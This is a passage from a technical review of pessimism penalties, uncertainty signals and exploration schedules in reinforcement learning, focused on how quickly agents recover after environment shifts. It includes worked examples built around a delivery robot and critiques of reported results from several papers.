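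The observed return, measured with the flawed reward, is 9.1. This is consistent with an agent walking straight to a goal in the far corner, since ten moves with nine step penalties earn 10 − 0.9. But reaching the goal should also raise the true return, which is −4.0. The paper defines an "alignment gap" as the absolute difference between the two returns and reports it as 3.2. The two returns differ by 13.1, and the average of the absolute differences over several runs cannot be smaller than that.

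The figures for the 10 × 10 grid have a similar problem. UARD made 274 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, which would add about 11 points per episode. Step penalties could subtract at most 8 points, if every episode ran to its limit of 80 steps, so the average should be at least about 3. Reaching the goal would add another 10. The reported average is 1.23. Another table in the paper gives 10 trap visits for UARD on a grid of the same size, also over the last 100 episodes.

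The trap counts still support the claim that UARD avoids traps, at least where disagreement identifies them. They are poor evidence that UARD becomes less cautious and performs well once it has learned enough, because an agent that wandered until time ran out would hit just as few traps. Inactivity can make other agents look safe in the same way.

Singha also tested a brief anomaly by adding 5.0 to the agent's state at step 500. The baseline's return fluctuated widely, while UARD's soon steadied because the rise in uncertainty reduced the effective reward and kept the agent from reinforcing what it had just experienced. Discounting the reward in this way is sensible when a sensor reading is faulty. After a lasting change, however, it would slow the agent's learning, because the strange data would be its only evidence about the new conditions.

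### When the penalty becomes a bonus

Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers an action's score assumes a positive mean. If the mean is negative, dividing it by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so the score rises.

Suppose the hospital stops rewarding deliveries, so the robot receives only negative rewards. Its estimates for the square are −4, −6 and −8, and the ring road is worth exactly −3. The ring road is better on average and more certain. At λ = 1, the linear penalty gives the square a score of −8, so the robot takes the ring road. The reciprocal formula gives the square −6/(1 + 2) = −2, so the robot takes the square, as it does for any λ above 0.5. As λ grows, the square's score approaches zero while the ring road's stays at −3, so an engineer who raised λ to make the robot safer would push it towards the less certain route.

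Negative values are common in Singha's grid. An agent that has found neither the goal nor the trap has experienced only step penalties, so its value estimates should drift below zero. In those states the filter favours uncertain actions, which would encourage exploration early in training. A reward shift like the one in Wibowo and colleagues' gridworld, where even a successful trip could earn a negative return, could also make an agent using the reciprocal formula prefer uncertain actions, without any change in λ.

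### Why λ does not transfer

Multiply every reward by a positive number k. The value estimates and their standard deviations also grow by a factor of k, as do the annotators' disagreements. The reciprocal score becomes

$$\frac{k\mu}{1+\lambda kU}=k\cdot\frac{\mu}{1+(k\lambda)U}.$$

The k in front multiplies every action's score and does not affect the ranking. The k beside λ does. Paying the robot in pence instead of tens of pence would make it behave as if its λ were ten times as large. Under the linear penalty the score becomes

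$$k\mu-\lambda k\sigma=k(\mu-\lambda\sigma),$$

and the ranking stays the same.

Larger rewards have the opposite effect in Conservative Q-Learning. They weaken the penalty relative to the squared error, because the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the Q-values while the squared error grows with their square.

| Method | Multiplying all rewards by 10 | Adding the same amount to all values |
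|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | No effect on the ranking | No effect on the ranking |
| Reciprocal penalty | Like multiplying λ by 10 | Can change the ranking |
| Conservative Q-Learning | Roughly like dividing α by 10 | No effect on the ranking |

Singha used λ = 2 both in the grids and for two simulated walking robots, one of which had a reference return of 110. Larger value estimates usually come with larger disagreements, so the same λ probably made the robots much more cautious than the grid agents. Dividing the uncertainty by the size of the mean would remove the dependence on reward scale. Singha suggests such a ratio for deciding when an agent should decline to act, but not for the score itself.

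A linear λ avoids this problem, but a value that works for one ensemble may still not work for another, because the members of one ensemble can disagree more than the members of the other even when both ensembles have learned equally little.

### Caution as a quantile

Choosing a quantile also avoids the problem of reward scale. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, study an agent that keeps a probability distribution over the environment's possible transition probabilities. To judge an action, the agent draws many sets of transition probabilities from that distribution, computes the expected value of the next state under each, and takes the q-quantile of the results. At q = 0.1, the agent believes there is a 90% chance that the true expected value is higher than the one it uses, so a lower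 q makes it more cautious.

With plenty of data, Song and colleagues prove, the quantile shifts the estimate for one step by an average of

$$z_q\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, and z_q is the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. This is the linear penalty with λ = −z_q. For q = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, λ is 1.28, 0.52 and 0.

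With little data, even the middle quantile is pessimistic about rare rewards. Take an environment with ten states, only one of which is valuable, and an agent that begins by treating all transition probabilities as equally plausible. On average, it gives an untried action a 10% chance of leading to the valuable state. The quantiles are lower:

| Quantile q | λ with plenty of data | Chance used before any trial |
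|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7.4% |

The number of states matters too, because a fixed q gives a weaker overall guarantee in a larger environment. Song and colleagues give a formula for a q low enough that the computed values hold in every state at once with a given probability. For a probability of 90%, the formula gives 1.7% with six states and 0.7% with sixteen. These levels are sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

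### A frozen lake and a river

Song and colleagues ran agents at all three quantiles in two kinds of environment that stayed fixed during each run. The first is a version of FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid to reach a goal. One action offers a shortcut, but it drops the agent into a hole 70% of the time in one variant and 90% in the other. An agent in a hole has a 20% chance of getting out at each step, so it stays there for about five steps on average.

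Over 100 runs, some caution helped: the agent at q = 0.3 generally had less regret than the less cautious one at 0.5. But the most cautious agent, at 0.1, could have more regret than the one at 0.3. All three did better than an agent that acts on a single random draw from its beliefs, because such a draw can make the shortcut look safe.

The benefit of caution here is a little surprising. The reward already accounts for the time lost in holes, so an agent with accurate beliefs should gain nothing on a single choice by discounting uncertain actions further. One possible reason is that the starting belief gives every untried action an average chance of one in sixteen of landing directly on the goal, even from the opposite corner. Mild pessimism may partly correct for that. Choosing the highest of several estimates also tends to select an overestimate, as in Buckman and colleagues' argument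 for pessimism.

The second environment, RiverSwim, is a chain of six or ten states. The agent can stay at the start for a reward of 0.005 or move along the chain to reach a much larger reward at the far end. With six states, the agent at q = 0.1 stayed near the start and had the most regret of the three, while the agent at 0.5 reached the far end more often. With ten states, all three stayed near the start, and their regret grew almost linearly.

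In FrozenLake, the best of these settings was an intermediate one. In the shorter river, the most cautious setting was the worst, and in the longer river, every setting was too cautious. Removing the penalty is not enough if the agent also has to search for a distant reward. The effect of a strong penalty on Zhang and colleagues' frozen planner also depended on the task.

### When mistakes cost more than successes gain

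Suppose an agent can either keep to a familiar action or take an uncertain one. The difference in value between them is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the agent's designers count each point of harm as k points. For a single choice, the uncertain action is worth taking when its expected gain exceeds k times its expected loss. Under a linear penalty, the agent takes it when m/σ exceeds λ. The best λ is therefore the ratio at which the two sides balance:

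$$\varphi(\lambda)+\lambda\Phi(\lambda)=k\big[\varphi(\lambda)-\lambda\Phi(-\lambda)\big],$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

| Weight on harm, k | Best λ for a single choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.72 |

The best λ rises slowly as harm is given more weight relative to gain. If the uncertainty estimate is accurate, the best λ is below 2 even when harm counts a hundred times as much as gain. If a much larger λ performs best in a sweep, it may therefore be compensating for an ensemble that understates its uncertainty. The calculation also leaves out what the agent would learn from trying the action. That information favours a smaller λ if the agent will face the same choice many times and one mistake is not disastrous.

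Harm can also reduce the reward directly, so that more caution improves performance. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of caution on Ant and Walker2d, two simulated robots that have to run fast without falling, and counted each fall as a violation. In the standard versions of these tasks, a fall also ends the episode, so a robot that stays upright has more time to earn reward.

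SHAPO applies pessimism in the policy update. Before each update, it finds a policy within a distance δ_Down of the current one that should perform worse. It then computes an update that would improve the worse policy and applies it to the current one. A larger δ_Down means more pessimism. Adding SHAPO to several safe-learning algorithms improved safety, return or both on the two running tasks and on two others in which a simulated robot must avoid hazards. Mani and colleagues tuned δ_Down, so these results show what a well-chosen setting can achieve, but provide less evidence about how quickly performance falls on either side of it.

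The SHAPO experiments did vary a different setting, the initial weight that one of the algorithms gives to safety costs, and SHAPO improved the trade-off between return and cost at every weight tested. The effect of pessimism also depended on where it was applied. Applying a similar adjustment only to the value network did not make exploration safer and sometimes increased the cost, because the adjustment treated overestimates and underestimates alike.

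### Learning less from a lucky discovery

Mani and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the policy chooses actions from a normal distribution. For an action at distance x from the usual one, measured in standard deviations, the ordinary update has a size proportional to x. SHAPO changes this to

$$(x\mp\rho)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{x^2-(x\mp\rho)^2}{2}\Big),\qquad \rho=\sqrt{2\delta_{\text{Down}}},$$

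with the minus sign after a bad result and the plus sign after a good one. At δ_Down = 0.005, the update for an action one standard deviation away changes by only about 1%. For an action three standard deviations away, the differences are large:

| δ_Down | Update after a bad result | Update after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 30% larger | 24% smaller |
| 0.02 | 67% larger | 43% smaller |

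This is useful when most unusual actions make the robot fall. But if a change in the environment makes an unusual action the right one, the agent's early successes with it will count for less than its early failures. A stronger setting widens that difference. The formula describes one action in isolation, and the experiments did not include such a change, so how much this would delay recovery is unknown.

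A fixed δ_Down also becomes more pessimistic as data accumulate. Mani and colleagues show that it corresponds to planning for a performance level at quantile

$$\Phi\big(-\sqrt{2n\,\delta_{\text{Down}}}\big)$$

of the agent's uncertainty, where n is the number of independent samples behind the policy. At δ_Down = 0.005, this is the 16th percentile after 100 samples, about the 2nd after 400 and roughly the 0.1th after 900. Holding the quantile fixed would instead require δ_Down to shrink in proportion to 1/n. Both approaches did better than the original algorithm. After a shift, however, the shrinking version would still count samples from the old environment, and could apply very little pessimism just when the agent knew least about the new one.

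### Which values does the penalty lower?

In a sweep, pessimism is a single quantity, but two agents can be equally pessimistic overall and lower different values. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that which values are lowered matters more than the overall amount of pessimism when an agent meets situations outside its training data.

The test uses a simulated arm with two joints, whose hand must reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits at one of four evenly spaced points on the circle during training, but can be anywhere on it during testing. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best, so a good value function should give the same values to every rotated copy of a situation.

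Weltevrede and colleagues trained networks to reproduce deliberately pessimistic values. They lowered one set of values equally in all four rotated copies and the other set unequally. They measured pessimism as the largest difference between a true value and its pessimistic version. The table gives average test returns over 50 runs, where the best possible return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
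|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

More pessimism made the results steadily worse with asymmetric values, but even an underestimate ten times the best return did no damage with symmetric ones. The comparison at 1 is the clearest because both networks still performed perfectly in training. At 10, the asymmetric network's training return had already fallen to 0.51, so its poor test result is not purely a failure to generalise.

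The paper also proves that symmetric pessimism of any size will, with high probability, not harm performance in the test situations, as long as the best action's value stays far enough above the others. The required margin does not depend on the amount of pessimism. The symmetric results may have improved at first because stronger pessimism lowered the values of poor actions more than those of good ones, which would have widened the margin. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and optimal behaviour in training, but the experiment used ordinary networks.

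The pattern of pessimism usually comes from the data. If the robot's old logs cover the eastern approach to the square but include hardly any trips from the west, a penalty on unfamiliar actions will lower the western values more, even if the two approaches are equally good. Changing λ changes the size of this gap but not the uneven coverage that causes it.

To try to correct the pattern directly, Weltevrede and colleagues trained an offline algorithm called Implicit Q-Learning on data from just one shoulder position, then tested it all around the circle. With data from a suboptimal policy, it scored 0.32. Adding rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.61. Penalising the policy for responding differently to rotated copies of a scene, instead of only training on them, raised it to 0.85. With a mixture of data, the three scores were 0.34, 0.68 and 0.96. These gains came from changing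 how the policy learned from the data, without reducing its pessimism.

The arm did not learn during the tests, and its joints worked as before, so the experiment measures transfer to new positions, not recovery. A symmetry that survives a change should help an agent recover, because one trial would inform its estimates for every rotated copy. But if roadworks close only the eastern approach, forcing both approaches to have the same value would make the robot avoid the western one too.

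### Sweeps before and after a change

The best λ in a sweep depends on how harmful errors are, the scale of the rewards and the coverage of the data. A sweep in an unchanging environment can find a setting that suits all three without showing that recovery from a shift would be slow.

In the worked example, the agent's usual action is worth 0.8 before the shift and the alternative 0.6. The agent chooses the usual action at λ = 0, 1 and 2, so if all three versions explore equally, they earn the same return. Comparing those returns would not reveal how differently the versions recover. After the shift, the usual action is worth 0.4. Even if all three versions detect the drop immediately, their recovery delays range from none at λ = 0 to roughly 4,000 steps at λ = 2.

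An unchanging environment can still expose some problems that would matter after a shift. The agents that stayed near the start of the longer river would probably also struggle if a change moved a good reward to the far end. But their failure measures how badly they search when they start untrained. After a shift, an agent also has old data and old value estimates, and it may have spent a long time learning to favor a route that no longer works.

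Even a sweep that includes a shift mixes the penalty's effect after the shift with its effect on what agents learned before it. Agents trained at different values of λ visit different places, so they reach the shift with different knowledge. As in the test for over-caution, an experimenter could separate these effects by copying one agent, this time at the moment of the shift, and giving each copy a different λ. Running the same copies in the old environment would show how much of the difference arises without a shift. The reverse experiment, with different penalties before the shift and the same penalty after it, would measure the effect of what the agents had learned under each penalty.

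If a reward shift makes every reward a tenth as large, the reciprocal formula behaves as though λ had also fallen to a tenth of its value. An agent might recover quickly because the shift itself had weakened its penalty. Repeating the test with a linear penalty, or rescaling λ to match the new rewards, would show whether that had happened.

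## How can an agent relax its caution after a change?

A fixed λ has to work both before and after a shift. An engineer who saw the shift could lower λ for a while and then raise it again, but an agent working alone has to judge when to do this from its own experience. Researchers have tried several signals: how erratic the agent's prediction errors are, how unlikely recent outcomes look, how large the errors are, and how well the data cover each state. The methods below use such signals to adjust the learning rate, an exploration bonus, the randomness of the policy or the optimism of the value estimates. None of them lowers a pessimism penalty after a real shift, so their results may not carry over to λ.

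### Trust that falls quickly and returns slowly

Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, give an agent a number between 0 and 1, called meta-trust, that controls how fast it learns. The number depends on the agent's temporal-difference errors. Such an error, δ, is the difference between the value the agent had estimated for a state and what it then found: the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. At each update t, the method computes the variance of the recent errors and a moving average of that variance:

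$$v_t=\operatorname{Var}(\delta_{t-k},\dots,\delta_t),\qquad \bar v_t=(1-\beta)\,\bar v_{t-1}+\beta v_t.$$

Trust τ rises if the current variance is below the average and falls otherwise:

$$\tau_t=\begin{cases}\min(1,\;\tau_{t-1}+\eta_{\text{up}}) & \text{if } v_t<\bar v_t,\\[2pt] \max(0,\;\tau_{t-1}-\eta_{\text{down}}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \eta_{\text{down}}>\eta_{\text{up}}.$$

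The agent's learning rate is a base rate times a multiplier that depends on trust. If, for example, trust falls by 0.10 after each bad update and rises by 0.02 after each good one, five bad updates cut it from 1 to 0.5, and restoring it takes 25 good ones. A single good update therefore cannot return the agent to its full learning rate.

The same asymmetry makes the rule sensitive to noise. Trust tends to fall if more than one update in six is bad, because it takes five gains of 0.02 to offset one loss of 0.10. But in steady training, the variance should be above its recent average roughly half the time by chance. Trust would then fall by about 0.04 per update on average and approach zero within about 25 updates, even though nothing had changed. An engineer could avoid this by moving the two rates closer together or by ignoring small rises in variance.

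The signal can also miss a real shift, because variance measures how much errors differ from one another, not how large they are. If the hospital cuts every reward by 3 points, all the robot's errors drop by 3. Once the window contains only errors from after the cut, their variance is the same as before until the robot's estimates begin to adjust. And if the robot is in the avoidance loop and keeps to the ring road, its errors there become small and regular, so trust returns even though the robot has learned nothing about the square.

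A low learning rate is an odd form of caution, because an agent that changes its estimates slowly spends longer on a route that has stopped working. Suppose the robot values crossing the square at 6, the shift lowers the true value to 0, and the ring road is worth 3. If each crossing moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the true value, the robot switches to the ring road after 7 crossings. At half that learning rate, it switches after 14.

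### Twenty-three induced collapses

Zhang and colleagues tested recovery by corrupting the training signal while leaving the environment unchanged. They resumed training from each of 23 well-performing checkpoints from one PPO run. For a time, they randomly flipped the sign of the advantage, which estimates how much better an action did than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. They then stopped the flips and continued training.

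If each sign flips with probability p, the average training signal is 1 − 2p times its normal size. A separate check on a few checkpoints used probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which on average leave 40% of the signal, none of it, and 40% pointing in the wrong direction, respectively.

The study measured each collapse by its depth, which is the highest return before the flips minus the lowest return during them, and by its ratio, which is the depth divided by that earlier peak. An agent whose return falls from 1,000 to 600 has a depth of 400 and a ratio of 0.4. The table shows how often the agent with the trust controller beat ordinary PPO.

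| Collapse ratio | Checkpoints | Higher final return | Better recovery efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 or more | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 23 | 13 | 12 |

These results are close to chance, since a fair coin would land heads at least 13 times in 23 tosses about 34% of the time. The six wins out of eight after moderate collapses look better, but a coin would land heads at least six times in eight tosses about 14% of the time, and the checkpoints are not independent because they come from the same run. After one very deep collapse, the agent did not recover at all in the time available.

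It is also unclear whether the experiment tested the error-variance signal. In their analysis of the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues describe a controller that cuts the learning rate by 15% when return drops sharply from one update to the next. This controller would react to the cut in hospital rewards, which error variance could miss, but it would also react to a batch whose return was low by chance.

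Even a decisive win would be weak evidence about recovery from a shift. Learning less limits the damage while the data are misleading, as with the brief anomaly in Singha's test, but it slows recovery after a lasting change.

### Renewing optimism when outcomes look unfamiliar

An optimistic agent's exploration bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, and it stays small after a shift because the old visits still count. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* presents DQUCB, an algorithm that enlarges the bonus when transitions start to look unfamiliar. For an action that the agent has tried t times in a given state, the bonus is

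$$b_t=\frac{c}{p(s'\mid s,a)}\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}},$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode, c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The ordinary algorithm, QUCB, uses the same formula without p, the likelihood that a density model gives to the next state s′.

At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, observes the next state, adds one to the visit count and computes the bonus. It then moves the action's Q-value toward the sum of the reward, the next state's value and the bonus. Finally, it refits the density model to its most recent transitions (100 in the experiments).

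Dividing the bonus by p has the same effect as multiplying the visit count by p². If the robot has crossed the square 100 times and the likelihood p of what it observes drops from 1 to 0.2, the bonus grows fivefold, as if the robot had crossed only four times. The robot then has a reason to go back and learn the new layout. As the window fills with new transitions, their likelihood rises and the bonus shrinks again. In a pessimistic agent, the same adjustment would enlarge the penalty and drive the robot away from the square.

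The researchers tested DQUCB on a version of FrozenLake where falling into a hole ends the episode. The agent moves in its intended direction with probability 1 − ε and slides to each side with probability ε/2. ε was 0 for the first 25,000 episodes, then 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4, depending on the run, for the next 25,000.

DQUCB had less regret than QUCB at all three intensities, and every method did worse as the ice became more slippery. At ε = 3/4, all of them had difficulty converging. At that setting, the agent moves in its chosen direction only 25% of the time and slides to each side 37.5% of the time, so it has little control over where it goes.

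A longer experiment had two shifts, and splitting its cumulative regret by period shows where the difference arose.

| Episodes | ε | QUCB | DQUCB | DQUCB with a window of one transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20,000 | 0 | 4,512 | 4,513.5 | 4,513 |
| 20,001–40,000 | 1/2 | 3,059 | 612.5 | 3,001 |
| 40,001–60,000 | 2/3 | 1,380 | 828 | 1,429 |
| Total | | 8,951 | 5,954 | 8,943 |

The algorithms performed equally well before the first shift, but after it DQUCB's regret was a fifth of QUCB's. This gain depended on the density model. It vanished with a window of one transition, and also when the researchers smoothed the likelihoods too heavily. With too much smoothing, the agent in effect missed the shift, and its total regret was 8,949.

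False alarms are possible too. In the paper's theory, p compares the likelihood of a transition before and after the shift, so it stays near 1 while nothing changes. The paper's code instead uses the likelihood of the next state given the current state and action, which is also low for a rare slip on unchanged ice. This likelihood stays low wherever outcomes vary a lot, so the bonus may remain large long after the density model has learned the slippery conditions. Part of DQUCB's gain may therefore come from exploring more on slippery ice rather than from detecting the change.

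Changes the agent doesn't observe are harder to handle. DQUCB updates only the action the agent has just taken. If the city reopens the square while the robot is using the ring road, what the robot observes on the ring road is as likely as before, and the square gets no new bonus.

### Exploring more as the environment drifts

*Tracking Drift* adjusts exploration continuously, without deciding whether a shift has occurred. It works with algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic, which reward the policy for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The paper's λ is the weight on entropy, not a pessimism penalty. Raising it makes the agent spread its choices over more actions, while a higher pessimism penalty makes the agent avoid uncertain ones.

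Let ξ be the distance that the best policy moves in one round. The paper derives an upper bound on regret in which each round contributes

$$C_1\frac{\xi}{\lambda}+C_2\lambda.$$

The fraction is the cost of following a moving target with too little exploration, and C₂λ is the cost of unnecessary randomness. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

$$-\frac{C_1\xi}{\lambda^2}+C_2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\sqrt{\frac{C_1\xi}{C_2}}.$$

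The best exploration strength therefore doubles when the drift quadruples. With both constants equal to 1, the best λ is 1 for a drift of 1, which gives a bound of 2, and the best λ is 2 for a drift of 4, which gives a bound of 4. If the drift rises to 4 and the agent stays at λ = 1, the bound is 5, which is 25% higher than necessary. If the drift then falls back to 1 and the agent stays at λ = 2, the bound is 2.5, also 25% higher than necessary. Under this bound, reacting too weakly and reacting too strongly are equally bad in relative terms. The calculation leaves out accidents, which could make extra exploration much more harmful.

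An agent cannot observe how far the best policy has moved, so the method substitutes a proxy ξ̂. By default this is the 90th percentile of the absolute temporal-difference errors in the current batch, with some smoothing. The online schedule then averages the proxy over the agent's whole history:

$$\lambda_t=\sqrt{\frac{C_1}{C_2}\cdot\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\hat\xi_i}.$$

Taken literally, this formula reacts slowly to a late change. If the proxy has been 1 for 10,000 updates and then jumps to 4, the average after another 100 updates is only 1.03. Exploration has then risen by 1.5%, whereas under the one-round calculation it should have doubled. Averaging over a shorter period would speed up the response but make it noisier. The proof also requires that the learning step never shrink. Because the method ties that step to λ, the guarantee does not strictly cover an agent that reduces exploration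 once the environment settles.

The proxy can set λ too high or too low. A burst of training noise can push λ so high that learning becomes unstable. A long calm period can bring it close to zero, leaving an almost deterministic policy that is slow to find anything new after a shift. The method therefore keeps λ between fixed limits. In tests, environmental changes reduced the area under the learning curve by an average of 31% with a fixed λ, 26% with the method but no limits, and 19% with the full method.

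All four algorithms tested recovered faster from abrupt changes. Besides the improvement for Soft Actor-Critic, the average share of training spent recovering fell from 12.1% to 8.4% for PPO, from 15.7% to 9.7% for SQL, and from 11.6% to 6.4% for MEow.

However, some of the method's benefit does not depend on reacting to change. With Soft Actor-Critic on simulated MuJoCo robots, it raised the area under the learning curve by 24% even when the environment stayed the same. The share of that area lost to abrupt changes fell only slightly, from 33% to 30%.

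More randomness can weaken the avoidance loop without changing the pessimism penalty. After the works, the robot's penalised scores were 0 for the square and 3 for the ring road. An idealised agent of this kind chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its score divided by the entropy weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 increases the share of trips on which the robot crosses the square from 4.7% to 18%. It then collects data about the square almost four times as fast, which by the earlier approximation would cut its recovery delay to about a quarter. But the extra randomness also makes the robot more likely to take other low-scoring streets, including any it has good reason to avoid.

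### Caution that varies from state to state

A single setting treats the robot's familiar streets and its unfamiliar ones alike. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, sets caution separately for each state according to how well a fixed dataset covers it. The method builds on Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates a state's value from the actions in the data using an expectile, a kind of lopsided average. The expectile at level τ is the number v for which

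$$\tau\,\mathbb E[\max(X-v,0)]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb E[\max(v-X,0)].$$

At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value in the data. (This τ is unrelated to trust.) If two equally common actions have values of 0 and 10, the expectile is 10τ, so a lower τ gives a more cautious estimate.

UNIQ chooses τ in three steps. It measures the disagreement σ(s) among three value networks. It then divides this by q̂, the 90th percentile of the networks' temporal-difference errors on a fifth of the data that it keeps out of training:

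$$u(s)=\frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q}.$$

This rescaling makes disagreement comparable between tasks with large and small rewards. Finally, an S-shaped function turns u into an expectile level:

$$\tau(s)=\tau_{\min}+\frac{\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}}{1+e^{5(u(s)-1)}}.$$

For most tasks, τ ranges from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Rescaled disagreement u | Expectile level τ | Estimated value (actions worth 0 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
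| 0.5 | 0.87 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 5.3 |

On nine standard robot datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for Implicit Q-Learning. The data and the environment stayed fixed, so these scores measure how well the method handles uneven coverage, not how it recovers from a shift.

They do not isolate the effect of the state-by-state adjustment either, because UNIQ also subtracts a penalty κσ from the values it uses as training targets. Upadhyay chose κ separately for each task. On one dataset for the one-legged Hopper robot, the score fell from 58.1 at κ = 0 to 47.5 at κ = 0.5 and 13.7 at κ = 1. On a Walker2d dataset, it fell only from 82.5 to 77.4 over the same range.

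Upadhyay reports that fixing τ cut the average score on four tasks from 59.4 to 49.1. But in the detailed results, the fixed-τ agent used κ = 1 throughout, while the full method used a κ chosen for each task. With κ = 1 for both, the adaptive agent averaged 48.0, slightly below the fixed one. It did better on three of the four tasks but much worse on the Hopper dataset above, where it scored 13.7 against 31.5. This suggests that much of the reported gain came from choosing κ well, but it is not strong evidence against adapting τ, because each figure comes from a single run.

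Calibration here means rescaling disagreement, unlike the calibrated value estimates of Cal-QL, which limit how pessimistic an agent can be. The rescaling takes time to become useful because errors on the held-out data are large early in training, so q̂ is large, u is small and τ is near its maximum almost everywhere. The threshold settled after about 300,000 steps, and on the difficult Hopper dataset the score stayed low until about 700,000 steps.

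A live agent using this method could relax at the wrong moment after a shift. Suppose the disagreement about the square is 1 and q̂ is 1, so that τ is 0.70. The works raise the disagreement to 1.5, but they also make the robot's predictions worse everywhere, and q̂ doubles when the method recalculates it on new data. As a result, u falls to 0.75 and τ rises to 0.81. The robot becomes less cautious about the square because its predictions about everything else have become less accurate.

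Keeping the old held-out data would prevent this but cause a different failure. The data from before the works cover the square well, so the networks may still agree about it, and the method would then treat it as safe. The statistical guarantee behind the threshold assumes that new data resemble the held-out data, which they do not after a shift. Upadhyay suggests updating the threshold continuously to reduce the lag, but in this example that would make the unwanted relaxation happen sooner.

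### A switching cost that follows current values

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent chooses among "options", behaviours that each last for several steps, such as following a corridor. Designers often penalise the agent for ending an option so that it does not switch at every step. A fixed penalty resembles a fixed λ because it discourages the agent from leaving its current option whether or not that option still works.

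Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, tie the charge to the agent's current value estimates. For an active option ω in state s, the target cost is

$$\max\Big\{0,\;Q(s,\omega)-\max_{\omega'\ne\omega}Q(s,\omega')\Big\},$$

the amount by which the active option beats its best alternative. If the robot values the ring road at 3 and the square at 1, leaving the ring road costs 2. Once it values the square at 3 or more, leaving is free. With a fixed charge of 2, a robot that chose greedily would keep to the ring road until the square looked more than 2 points better.

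The value-based cost was tested in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. The goal was moved after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, agents with the value-based cost succeeded 52.0% of the time on average, compared with 18.0% for a fixed cost and 15.0% for a cost that declined with the option's duration. All ten runs of each method eventually recovered, meaning that they reached a success rate of at least 90% over 20 consecutive episodes.

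Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points for the value-based cost and 38.2 for the fixed one. With ten episodes per run, the fixed cost's average of 18.0 and standard deviation of 38.2 are possible only if eight runs never reached the goal, one reached it eight times and one reached it every time. Most fixed-cost agents therefore failed completely in those ten episodes, while the change barely affected the other two.

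When Ammoura and colleagues instead moved the obstacles and blocked the learned path, the value-based agents succeeded in all of the first ten episodes, while agents with the fixed cost succeeded in 87.0%. The value-based agents also had a higher success rate before either change, 99.2% against 92.6%, so some of their advantage may come from what they had already learned.

This method depends on the value estimates being roughly right. The agent learns to predict the penalty for switching, and after a change its predictions may reflect the old values for a while. The penalty for switching to an alternative the agent has undervalued also stays high. It disappears when the estimates change, but it doesn't make the agent gather the data that would change them.

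### Missed shifts, false alarms and early relaxation

| What the method adjusts | A shift it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, by error variance | Every reward falls by the same amount | Ordinary fluctuations in the errors |
| Exploration bonus, by likelihood | A change to an action the agent no longer takes | A rare but normal outcome |
| Policy randomness, by error size | A late change after a long calm period | A burst of training noise |
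| Optimism in each state, by coverage | New rules in a familiar state | Networks that disagree for reasons other than poor coverage |
| Switching cost, by current values | An improvement in an option the agent undervalues | An error in the value estimates |

A false alarm in the trust rule or in UNIQ makes the agent more cautious, so it learns slowly or undervalues a state. In DQUCB and the entropy schedule, a false alarm makes the agent explore, which also lowers its reward. In the HiP3 experiment from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, the optimistic policies did worse than the pessimistic ones on all four tasks that had not changed.

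False alarms can outnumber real ones because shifts are usually rare. Suppose the city changes a route once in 10,000 trips and the robot's detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000. Even if the detector catches every real change, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false, so the robot will usually relax its caution when nothing has changed.

An agent can also detect a real shift and relax correctly, but then stop being careful before it has learned the new dangers. Suppose a crossing of the rebuilt square normally earns 7 points, but one in twenty ends in a collision that loses 80. The average is 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 80 = 2.65, so the ring road, at 3, is slightly better. Yet the robot has a 60% chance of making its first ten crossings without a collision. After such a run, its errors are small and regular, the transitions look familiar, and its networks may well all estimate a crossing's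 value at about 7. These signals all suggest that caution is no longer necessary.

Even after a collision, the 90th percentile of the errors could stay low, because collisions make up only 5% of the crossings. A quiet period is therefore a poor reason to relax caution when harm is rare but serious. The number of crossings since the works is a better guide, though the number needed can be large. The robot would need 59 crossings to have a 95% chance of experiencing at least one collision.

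## When is slower recovery worth accepting?

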